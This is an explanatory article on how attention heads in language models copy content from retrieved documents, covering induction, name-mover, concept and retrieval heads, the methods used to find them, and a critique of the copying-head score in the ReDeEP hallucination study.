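# Copying attention heads in language models and the loss of retrieved content

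## How does a language model turn retrieved text into an answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using retrieved documents. A search component finds relevant passages, software places them in the model's input with the question, and the model generates an answer from both. Developers use RAG to supply facts that the model lacks or that have changed since its training. This reduces errors, but a model can still contradict a correct and relevant passage in its input. One proposed explanation involves copying heads. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in a text to another, and copying heads are those that raise the score of whatever token they read. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) argued in *ReDeEP* that models give wrong answers despite having good documents partly because information picked up by these heads is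 lost before it reaches the answer.

In the slides for that paper, Sun and colleagues begin with an example that the model answers correctly. The retrieved text says that China's Chang'e-6 mission brought back 1,935.3 grams of lunar samples, and the user asks how many grams the mission returned. Llama-2-70B, a language model from Meta, answers 1,935.3. The slides give 1,731 grams as the figure in the model's own memory. The model therefore has to carry the right number from the middle of a document to the end of the text, and choose it there over the wrong number in its memory.

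### From the document to the next token

Llama-2 is a decoder-only transformer, a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Llama-2 treats each digit as a separate token, and both candidate figures begin with 1. Thousands separators aside, the token after "the mission collected 1" will be 9 if the answer comes from the document and 7 if it comes from memory.

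The model converts each token into a vector, a row of numbers that it looks up in its embedding matrix. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

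At the outset the vector at the final "1" contains nothing about the document. Only attention heads can change that, since no other component reads across positions. With vectors written as rows, the output of one head at position i is

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O

where j runs over all positions up to and including i. The vector x(j) is the residual stream at position j when the head reads it. The attention weight a(i,j) is a number between 0 and 1, and the weights for a given i add up to 1. The matrix W_V projects x(j) down to a much smaller vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and W_O projects the result back up to full size. Imagine a head that, at the final "1", puts a weight of 0.7 on the document's "9". Its output is then 0.7 times the transformed vector of that "9", plus small shares of other positions. The layer adds this output to the residual stream, and the last position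 now carries information about a digit that may stand hundreds of tokens earlier.

The head computes the weights separately. It multiplies x(i) by a matrix W_Q and each x(j) by a matrix W_K, takes the dot product of the two results, divides it by a constant, and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers summing to 1. Researchers call this part of the head the QK circuit (for query and key) and the product W_V · W_O the OV circuit (for output and value). The QK circuit determines which positions the head reads, and the OV circuit determines what it writes about them. Elhage and colleagues, who write the matrices in the opposite order because they use column vectors, stress that the two circuits are separable. For the lunar figure, this means that a head with a perfect copying OV circuit is useless if its QK circuit selects the wrong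 number in the document, and a head that reads the right number may write something about it that does nothing to promote a 9.

A model has many such heads. Llama-2-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the example, has 1,024. Sun and colleagues looked for the mechanism in this smaller model. The heads in each layer work in parallel, and the layer adds all their outputs to the residual stream.

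The feed-forward layer (FFN) comes next in each layer and transforms each position on its own. It compares the running vector with a large set of learned key vectors, and each matching key adds its value vector in proportion to the match. Researchers commonly credit these layers with storing facts. On that account, a vector representing something like "weight of the samples from a Chang'e mission" could match a key whose value promotes 1,731. However, earlier work cited in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found attention heads that also promote memorised answers. The division that *ReDeEP* builds on, between heads that carry context and feed-forward layers that hold memory, is therefore too simple.

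After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets this out for a single candidate token w:

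logit(w) = Σ (attention outputs · u_w) + Σ (FFN outputs · u_w) + x⁰ · u_w

Here u_w is the column of W_U for w, and x⁰ is the original embedding at the last position. The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales the terms.

In an invented example, the attention heads together add 5 points to the logit of "9", the digit in the document, and 1 point to that of "7". The feed-forward layers add 1 point to "9" and 4 to "7". The totals are 6 and 5, which makes "9" about 2.7 times as probable as "7". If the heads added 2 fewer points to "9", the totals would be 4 and 5, and "7" would be more likely, even though the document is the same and the heads may still be attending to exactly the same place in it.

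### Hallucination and knowledge conflict

The figure of 1,731 grams is part of the model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its weights, or parameters. When a passage in the input contradicts this knowledge, there is a context-memory conflict. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) distinguishes this from contradictions between two retrieved passages and from inconsistencies within the model's memory.

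A conflict is a property of the inputs, and the answer may still be right, as it is in the Chang'e-6 case. Sun and colleagues use the term "RAG hallucination" for statements in the output that the retrieved text contradicts or does not support, and they study only cases where that text is accurate and relevant. The error can be as small as writing a percent sign where the document has a per mille sign, as the model does in one of their examples.

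Sun and colleagues take their main example of failure from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model answers that people checked against the source passages. In the example, the model answers a question about how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the passage, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommends 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. Sun and colleagues present this as another conflict between the passage and the model's memory, and give the remembered range as 24 to 32 weeks. But the range the model wrote is in the passage, one clause before the correct one. It is plausible that the model copied faithfully from the wrong place, which is a different fault from failing to copy.

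Niu and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models of 2023, and two annotators marked each one. They found at least one hallucination in 43.1% of the responses. In question answering, the number of answers with hallucinations ranged from 48 of 989 for GPT-4 to 510 of 989 for Llama-2-7B. Those rates are of little use for judging current systems, but the labels matter because *ReDeEP* draws much of its evidence from this collection. The annotators separated conflicts with the source from "baseless" additions, which were considerably more common, especially in question answering. They also marked a statement as hallucinated if the source did not contain it, even if it might well be true. An answer that gives the correct 1,935.3 grams and then adds a true but unsourced landing date would therefore count as a hallucination. The model has not lost any figure from the document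 in that case, so lost figures cannot explain every response labelled as a hallucination.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how often models answer from memory when the context contradicts it. They gave 31 open models prompts that state a falsehood, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the fact. It is debatable which answer is desirable here, since the context is wrong, but the conflict between context and memory is of the same kind. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, though model families differed widely. Rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test when the prompt contained no conflicting statement, so when they repeated the author given in the context, they had no memorised answer to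 override. A prompt is informative about this conflict only if a rival answer exists, as it does in the Chang'e-6 example.

### Looking inside the computation

The output alone does not reveal which component did what. Three methods recur in the research on copying heads.

The logit lens treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as though it were the final one, applying the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix. In the running example, it would give scores for "9" and "7" after every layer, showing where one rises above the other. Fouilhé and colleagues did this with the two candidate capitals and found that, in every model family, the scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network. An early layer may encode the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix does not convert into a high score, so a low score at layer 5 is weak evidence that the information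 is missing there. The same multiplication also works on the output of a single head or layer, a variant that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct logit attribution.

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros or, better, with its average over many texts, since zero has no special meaning in the network. If the model stops answering 1,935.3 when a certain head is off, the head contributed something to that answer, but the test doesn't show what. The head might have helped with the grammar of the sentence or with making the answer a number.

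Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. For the lunar case, an experimenter would prepare a clean copy of the document with 1935.3 and an altered copy with, say, 1835.3. They would run the model on the clean copy and save its activations, then run it on the altered copy while replacing one head's output with the saved version. If the model now answers with the 9 instead of the 8, that head's output was sufficient to restore the original answer. Patching from the altered run into the clean one tests whether the head is necessary for that answer.

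The two tests can disagree. When two heads do the same job, replacing either one leaves the answer intact, so both look unnecessary. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect on the logit, so a head can matter much more than its removal suggests. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. If both prompts ask for a weight in grams, patching would miss a head that registers this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the outcome also depends on details such as how one corrupts the prompt and measures the change.

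With these methods, one can ask where the correct figure gets lost in a version of the Chang'e-6 case where the document gives 1,935.3 grams but the model answers 1,731. Perhaps no head read the figure when it was needed. A head may have read it but written too little, or a later component may have cancelled what the head wrote. Or the copied digit may have reached the last layer intact, but the feed-forward layers added more to the competing digit. Each of these failures would produce the same wrong answer but require a different repair.

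## How does an attention head copy a token from the context?

For a head at the final "1" to copy the 9 in 1,935.3 from the document, its QK circuit must direct attention to the position of that 9, and its OV circuit must write a vector that raises the logit of "9".

The writing step is the easier one to inspect, because in the simplest models it comes down to a fixed table. The table is the product of four weight matrices:

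W_E · W_V · W_O · W_U

W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The product has one row for each token the head might read and one column for each token that might come next. Each entry is the change in the column token's logit when the head reads the row token with an attention weight of 1. In a copying head, the diagonal entries, where the row and column tokens are the same, are large and positive.

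Elhage and colleagues examined these tables in transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Most heads used much of their capacity for copying. In deeper models the table is only an approximation, because a head in layer 20 receives vectors that the previous 19 layers have changed.

### A three-token example

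Suppose the whole text is "1 9 1". The first two tokens start the figure in the document, the last token starts the answer, and the vocabulary contains only 1, 9 and 7. All the numbers here are invented.

The QK circuit compares the last position with each of the three positions, including itself, and gives scores of 0, 2.08 and 0. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 8 and 1. It then divides each result by their sum, 10, to get attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

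The OV table has a strong diagonal:

| Token that the head reads | Change in logit of "1" | Change in logit of "9" | Change in logit of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| "9" | 0 | +5 | +1 |
| "7" | 0 | +1 | +5 |

The head's effect is the sum of the rows for the tokens it reads, each multiplied by that token's attention weight. For the logit of "9", this gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4. The logit of "7" rises by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, because this head also slightly promotes a digit similar to the one it reads. The logit of "1" rises by 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. The bottom row has no effect because the text contains no "7".

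Suppose the rest of the model has memorized 1,731, and so gives logits of 0 to "1", 1 to "9" and 3 to "7". Without the head, "7" is about 7.4 times as probable as "9". Adding the head's output raises the three logits to 1, 5 and 3.8, which makes "9" about 3.3 times as probable as "7".

If the head instead puts a weight of 0.8 on the first "1" and 0.1 on each of the other two positions, it adds 4.5 to the logit of "1", 0.5 to that of "9" and 0.1 to that of "7", and the model writes a second 1. The OV circuit copies as well as before, but the head attends to the wrong position. The head can also fail with the original attention weights. If the diagonal entry for "9" is reduced from 5 to 1, the head adds 0.8 to both "9" and "7", and the remembered digit has the higher logit, 3.8 against 1.8. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights could not tell this second failure from the successful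 case.

The separation of the two circuits also causes errors, because what a head writes after reading a token cannot depend on the position that receives it. If a head helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by reading "keep", it must also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models, and presume that other components partly mask them in larger ones.

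### Induction heads

The last token is a 1, and a 9 is not inherently a better match for it than any other digit, so it is not obvious how the QK circuit could single out the 9 in a real document. A one-layer model can only rely on statistics from training, so it attends to tokens that tend to follow a 1. Elhage and colleagues found a more powerful method in two-layer models, where two heads work in sequence. They named the second one an induction head.

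1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head reads, at every position, the token just before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The vector at the document's "9" now contains the information that a 1 came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these records. The key at the document's "9" represents the preceding 1.
3. At the end of the text, the induction head computes its query from the current token, which is also a 1. This query matches the key at "9", and most of the attention weight goes there.
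4. The OV circuit copies the token at that position and raises the logit of "9".

Because the keys are shifted, a match on "1" leads to the token after it. When there is no match, the head attends to the first token of the text, where it has almost nothing to copy. The method checks whether tokens are the same, so it works even for pairs that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues showed the heads working on random tokens repeated three times.

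Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by this behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. They proposed that such heads account for most of the improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced this improvement. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, chiefly that the heads form early in training, at the same time as the model suddenly gets better at using context.

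*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from newer models. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Models could predict the next token in these sequences only from the context, which makes the sequences a purer test of copying than ordinary text.

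In a retrieved document, matching a single token is often not enough. The digit 1 may also appear in a launch date or a distance, followed by a different token each time. The same 2025 study gives "the" and "New" as examples of words that can have many different successors within one text. Some of the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined had an earlier head that attended more than one token back, presumably so that induction heads could match longer strings.

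Longer matches still don't explain how a head finds the first token of the answer in the document. If the document says that the mission "brought back" 1,935.3 grams and the model writes that the mission "collected" that amount, there is no earlier "collected" to match, so the heads that copy the first digit must locate it some other way.

### Name-mover heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, finds the place in the context to copy from. Their prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

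Three heads in the last layers, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, do most of the copying. At the end of the sentence, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and raise its logit. Their OV circuits promote almost any name they attend to, so they would also raise the logit of "John" if they attended to it. Heads in earlier layers control where the name movers attend, and therefore which name they copy.

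At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John". The information consists of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the greater effect. Induction heads also take part, but here their output marks a position instead of supplying the next word. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from sentences with unrelated names, the name movers attended more to "John".

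The researchers used this account to design sentences that should mislead the model. They inserted a statement that Mary had a good day, so that both names occurred twice before the end. The model then scored the wrong name above the correct one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The inserted sentence did not change the name movers' weights. The error probably arose because the earlier heads could no longer use repetition to distinguish the names, but Wang and colleagues didn't trace the mechanism in these altered sentences. The error resembles the ultrasound answer, in which the model gave a range that appears in the passage, but one clause before the correct one.

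Even in this small model, finding every copying head was hard. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Two further heads lowered the score of the name they read. The prompts followed 15 templates, and each name was a single token. In the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer attended to neither name. The idea of a copying head comes partly from name movers, but other models may not contain the same parts.

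### Copying a word's meaning

A copying head can promote a token that differs from the one it attends to. Even some of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models did this with words such as "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At "R", certain heads attended to the complete "Ralph" earlier in the text and made "alph" more likely to come next. Translation is further from literal copying, since a word and its translation may share no tokens and may differ in length.

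Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as described above, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

To find the second kind, the researchers used words and names that consist of several tokens. For example, "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They prepared a prompt with a random sequence that ends in "waxwing" and then begins again, and a corrupted prompt with a different first half. They moved the output of one head from the first prompt into the second, at the position just before the repeated "w", and measured the probability of "ax" one step later. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has reached "w" is probably carrying the whole word. A parallel test with random tokens identified heads that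 promote only the next token. The two rankings of heads had little overlap in any of the four models, which had about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Token heads and concept heads also attend to different positions. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", its token heads attend to the first token of the word and its concept heads attend to the last, "ane". Earlier research found that models tend to gather information about a whole word or name at its last token.

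Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head while Llama-2-7B continued lists of words. Without its main concept heads, the model became worse at producing translations, synonyms and antonyms, but could still repeat nonsense tokens. It could still translate without its main token heads, but failed to repeat nonsense tokens. It repeated ordinary English words well in both conditions, so either kind of head was enough for this task. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, while the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The division between concept and token heads is also less sharp for single-token words.

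The models' outputs without token heads are more informative than the scores. When the researchers disabled 32 of these heads and prompted Llama-2-7B to repeat a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. Both models kept almost all of the content but changed the wording.

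In a patching experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the output of the concept heads from a prompt that asks for the Spanish word for "child" to be translated into Italian. They inserted it into a prompt that asks for a different Japanese word to be translated into Chinese, and the model produced the Chinese word for "child". This suggests that the concept heads delivered the meaning and other parts of the model determined the language. The effect was strongest when the researchers moved the output of about 80 heads together, so no single head did this alone.

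With retrieved documents, this kind of copying is harmless where a paraphrase would do, as when a passage says "ultrasound" and the answer says "scan". A figure such as 1,935.3 has no synonyms, so a paraphrase won't do. A reasonable guess is that figures depend on token heads, as nonsense strings do, but experiments on word lists cannot show whether they do.

### When the two routes favour different answers

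A model that repeats an English word can use both routes because they lead to the same result. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the routes can give different answers. In one prompt, a technician thought he was having a bad day, and a customer felt energetic because she had slept well. The model must choose a pronoun for the technician. Retrieving the technician together with his pronoun gives "he", whereas repeating the latest pronoun gives "she". Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 83.2% of cases when the prompt had no sentence about a customer, and in 51.2% when it had one.

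Trinley and colleagues associate the first strategy with concept-level copying and the second with token-level copying. They used patching to look for the heads behind each, then disabled those heads on 50 prompts not used in the search. Disabling 11 concept-copying heads reduced OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, and disabling 29 reduced Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.88 to 0.30. Disabling the same number of random heads reduced accuracy by at most 0.07. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy fell by 0.04 whether the disabled heads were concept-copying or random.

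The results for the token route are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, though the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as both 0.28 and 0.40. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the routes compete, and that these models found the right pronoun more often once their tendency to repeat the latest one was weaker. But in the paper's example for this test, the technician's sentence comes after the customer's, so the latest pronoun is also the correct one. Competition between the routes would not explain a gain on such a prompt. In OLMo-2-1B, disabling 72 token heads instead lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44.

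The study also found that stereotypes share the concept route. A model may link "technician" to "he" because of its training, even when the text uses "they". In the experiments, the representations of this stereotype overlapped with those of the pronoun given in the text, while the representation of the latest pronoun was more distinct. If that is right, a head that copies meanings can output something from the model's memory along with, or instead of, what the document states.

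### Copying names in Qwen3-8B

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) examined what exact copying requires. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, on 100 names, nearly all of famous people. Half were single tokens, such as "Einstein" and "Orwell", and half had two tokens, such as "Emily Dickinson". Each name was placed in five short prompts. One said that the person was a friend and asked for the friend's name. Others mentioned a name badge, a visitors' register or a fact to remember, and the last was a list in which only one item was a person's name. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they contained the exact name, another name for the same person, the wrong name, no name or garbled text.

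Their first method, which they call genie-in-a-bottle, allows the last position to read the name only within a block of consecutive layers. It needs a control copy of the prompt, in which an unrelated token replaces the name, and three runs of the model:

1. The researchers run the original prompt up to the start of the block and save the vector at the name's position.
2. They insert this vector at the same position in the control copy, run the layers in the block and save the vector at the last position.
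3. They insert that second vector into a fresh run of the control copy, at the end of the block, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

If the answer is "Einstein", the last position must have picked up the name inside the block. Another method, attention lobotomy, sets selected attention weights to zero after the softmax. This leaves the weights on all other tokens unchanged, whereas masking a token before the softmax would redistribute its weight among them.

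With blocks of 8, 10 or 12 layers, the model never recovered the name when the block was in the first half of the network. The success rate was high around layer 20. For blocks of 8 or 10 layers, it dropped sharply around layer 24 and rose again towards the end. Blocks of 12 layers did best near the end, where they no longer included the layers around 20. Attention lobotomy, which prevented all reading of the name within 8 layers, gave consistent results. It did little damage in the first half of the network and the most damage just past the middle and at the end. Around layer 24, it caused almost no failures in four of the five prompts.

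He and colleagues conclude that two groups of layers in the second half are both necessary and sufficient for copying a name. The sufficiency result comes only from one-token names in four of the prompts, after the researchers discarded cases in which the model gave a wrong name or garbled text when the other tokens in the prompt could not attend to the name. They also counted any correct name for the person as a success, so the result shows that the two groups were sufficient to recover who the person was, but not that they were sufficient to copy the exact token.

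The first half of the network also contributes. In a further test, layers outside the block could also read the name's position in the control copy, where the unrelated token stood. Success generally went up, even though this token should have competed with the name. He et al. infer that early attention to the position helps later layers read the name there, even though the early layers found the wrong content.

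The next experiment stopped the other tokens from attending to the name, but the last position could still attend to every token in the prompt, including the name. In almost half of the cases, the model then identified the right person in different words. For "Orwell" it answered "George", which isn't in the prompt, so the model must have learned it in training. For "Tolkien" it answered "J. R. R. Tolkien", which few readers would call a mistake, so not every inexact answer counted is a loss.

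The damage was greater in the friend and list prompts, where the model gave many wrong names and many answers that were not names at all. When the list contained "Nobel", the model gave the person's name as "Mouse", another item on the list. In these two prompts, the last position attended much less to the name in the late layers than before. When the researchers restored its original attention weights, almost all answers referred to the right person again. Letting the other tokens read the name in just two layers also brought back many exact answers, and layers 5 and 6 worked best.

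The last position seems to read the name directly rather than collect a copy from the surrounding tokens. When He and colleagues stopped the last position from reading the name directly but let the other tokens read it, nearly all the answers were wrong. The surrounding tokens seem to hold information that guides how the last position reads the name, much as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small guide the name movers without supplying "Mary" themselves.

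He and colleagues report an exception when they added a short description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". The model then recovered more names, though most answers were still wrong. Descriptions of someone else did not help, and "a human" helped very little. They take this to mean that a correct and closely related description can store the name. But the result does not show that the description stored anything, because a model that had lost the name and guessed a famous physicist would also be right more often with a correct description than with a wrong or vague one.

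A model can therefore fail to copy a name exactly while preserving its meaning, and exact copying depends on more than the heads that do the final copying. In the three prompts other than the friend and list prompts, the last position's attention to the name hardly changed, but the model often replaced the name with another one for the same person. Checking where the last position attends would not have revealed the problem. The model lacked information that other tokens had received from the name, in some cases many layers earlier.

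It is unclear how these layers relate to the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found. Those heads are mostly in the first half of the network, where He and colleagues found that the last position barely extracts the name directly. The studies used different models and tests, and He and colleagues measured whole layers instead of individual heads.

Their evidence comes from a single model and from prompts of a few short sentences. A retrieved passage may run to hundreds of tokens and mention several people. It may also concern people and figures that the model has never encountered, so the model has no second name to use instead. If the document were about an unknown Ms Orwell, "George" would be wrong.

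## How are copying heads found, and what happens when they are removed?

Sun and colleagues make a claim about particular heads in Llama-2-7B, so it matters how they selected them. Because the model has 1,024 heads, researchers need a test that gives each one a score. Some tests use only the model's weights, while others record what each head does as the model answers questions. The tests measure different things and often select different heads.

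### The eigenvalue test

The test that Elhage and colleagues proposed uses only the OV table, M = W_E · W_V · W_O · W_U. In a simple copying head, the diagonal entries of M are large and positive. But a head may also treat tokens as groups, for example by promoting all digits when it reads one of them. Eigenvalues describe both kinds of behaviour. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens, v, that M only rescales:

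v · M = λ · v

If the eigenvalue λ is positive, reading the combination raises the logits of that same combination, which is a form of copying. If λ is negative, reading it lowers them. Under this test, a head counts as a copying head if most of its eigenvalues are positive.

In the three-token table from the previous section, each digit adds 5 to its own logit, and "9" and "7" also add 1 to each other's. The table's eigenvalues are 5 for "1" alone, 6 for "9" plus "7", and 4 for "9" minus "7". A single "9" is half the sum of the last two combinations, so the head adds (6 + 4)/2 = 5 to "9" and (6 − 4)/2 = 1 to "7", which matches the table. If the eigenvalue for "9" minus "7" were −4 instead, the head would add 1 to "9" and 5 to "7", so it would still promote both digits but favour the wrong one.

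Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying. Suppose that reading "9" adds 1 to "9" and 3 to "7", while reading "7" adds 1 to "7" and nothing to "9". Both eigenvalues are 1, but a head that reads "9" makes "7" a more likely answer than "9". The test also counts every eigenvalue equally, regardless of size. Some eigenvalues of an actual OV table are complex numbers, so the result depends on how those are counted. Sun and colleagues describe the original test as using the number of positive real eigenvalues in one appendix and the proportion of positive eigenvalues in another.

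Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so M has about a billion entries for every head. Sun and colleagues replaced the eigenvalue test because they considered it too expensive for large models. However, there is an exact shortcut. Everything a head reads passes through a vector of only 128 numbers in this model, so M has at most 128 nonzero eigenvalues. They are the same as the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix with 128 rows and 128 columns:

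W_O · W_U · W_E · W_V

To see why, write A for W_E · W_V and B for W_O · W_U. Then M is A · B, and the small matrix is B · A. Suppose v · A · B = λ · v, with λ not zero. Multiplying both sides by A gives

(v · A) · (B · A) = λ · (v · A)

so v · A is an eigenvector of the small matrix with the same eigenvalue. It cannot be zero, since v · A · B would then be zero as well. The same argument in the other direction shows that the small matrix has no additional nonzero eigenvalues. The product W_U · W_E is the same for every head, so a researcher computes it once and then works with small matrices. At least 31,872 of the 32,000 eigenvalues of M are zero, which means that a share of positive eigenvalues is only informative if it leaves out the zeros.

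Even the exact test ignores the QK circuit. A head can have nothing but positive eigenvalues and never attend to the retrieved document.

### The ranking in *ReDeEP*

In place of the eigenvalues, Sun and colleagues calculate a copying-head score in four steps:

1. They compute the trace of M, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.
2. For each row of M, they construct a Gershgorin disc. Its centre is the row's diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of all the other entries in the row. A theorem guarantees that every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs.
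3. They collect the points where the discs begin and end, and count the outliers among them. An outlier lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third.
4. They rank the heads by number of outliers, from fewest to most, and by the absolute value of the trace, from largest to smallest. The sum of the two ranks is the score.

The trace is a reasonable quantity to use in identifying copying heads, because it adds up, over the whole vocabulary, how much reading each token raises that token's own logit. But Sun and colleagues use it to estimate whether a head has more positive or more negative eigenvalues. It cannot show this, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and one large eigenvalue can outweigh several small ones. For example, a head with eigenvalues of 5, −1 and −1 has a trace of 3, although two of the three are negative.

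The discs are meant to correct this estimate. They work well in the three-token table, where every disc is centred at 5 and has a radius of at most 1, so every eigenvalue must lie between 4 and 6. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each radius is the sum of the sizes of 31,999 entries. If their average size is just 0.01, the radius is about 320, and a disc centred at 5 extends from −315 to 325, so the eigenvalue could have either sign. It is also unclear why fewer outliers among the ends of the discs would mean that more eigenvalues are positive.

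The absolute value in the last step causes a more serious problem, because the formula as printed gives the same score to a head that copies and a head that suppresses what it reads just as strongly. Reversing the sign of every entry in a head's OV table, so that reading "9" lowers the logit of "9" by 5, changes the trace from 15 to −15, but its absolute value is still 15. The discs become mirror images of the old ones, so the number of outliers stays the same too.

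Elhage and colleagues noticed some heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the current token, and suggested that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. Sun and colleagues suspect that heads that suppress copying cause some of the losses they describe. If they calculated the score as printed, some of the heads they labelled as copying heads could be these suppressing heads. They may have used the signed trace instead, in which case the selected heads would better fit the name "copying heads".

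A ranking also doesn't show how many heads are copying heads, because even a model with none would have 32 highest-ranked heads. Sun and colleagues used the top 32 when they added noise to attention in Llama-2-7B, but their hallucination detectors use between 1 and 11 heads, depending on the model, the dataset and the version of the detector.

### Finding heads by what they read

A behavioural test avoids the problem of heads that could copy but never attend to the document. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used one. It is based on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers insert a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. One needle was that the best way to spend time in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Wu and colleagues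 checked that the models could not answer the questions from memory.

A head receives credit for a token if the model generates a token from the needle and the head's highest attention weight is on that same token in the needle. The retrieval score is

score = needle tokens for which the head receives credit / all tokens in the needle

A head that receives credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. In the lunar example, a head receives credit if its highest attention weight is on the document's "9" when the model writes "9".

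Wu and colleagues used three sets of needles and texts, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions for the needle, for about 600 tests per model. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, between 3% and 6% of heads passed this threshold, while between 45% and 73% scored zero. Fine-tuning a model for chat or for longer texts barely changed which heads scored highly, so the heads must form mainly during the original training.

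The set of active heads depends on the text. In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long inputs, 12 heads received credit for at least one token in every test. Weaker heads received credit only for some tokens or texts. With the San Francisco needle, some heads were active for the whole sentence and others only for a part, such as "in Dolores Park". A list of retrieval heads is therefore based on averages over many answers, and a head on the list may do nothing for a particular digit.

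The retrieval score is based on the head's attention and the whole model's output, regardless of whether the head contributed to that output. A head that puts a weight of 0.8 on the document's "9" but writes nothing that affects the logits would receive the same full credit as a head that attends to the digit and copies it. A third head might put 0.5 on the first token of the text and 0.4 on the "9", and do much of the copying without receiving any credit. The score also underrates the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found, because they attend to the last token of a word when the model is about to write its first token.

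*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) drops the requirement that the tokens match. The researchers gave models a question, one relevant document and many irrelevant ones, and measured attention from the question to the relevant document. *DySCO* (2026) gives the formula:

QRScore = Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i,j)

where i runs over the tokens of the question and j over those of the relevant document. If the question has 10 tokens and a head puts an average of 0.4 of its attention on that document, the score is 4. Researchers typically keep the top 1% to 2% of heads, which would be 10 to 20 heads in Llama-2-7B. Since heads can only read earlier positions, the documents must come before the question.

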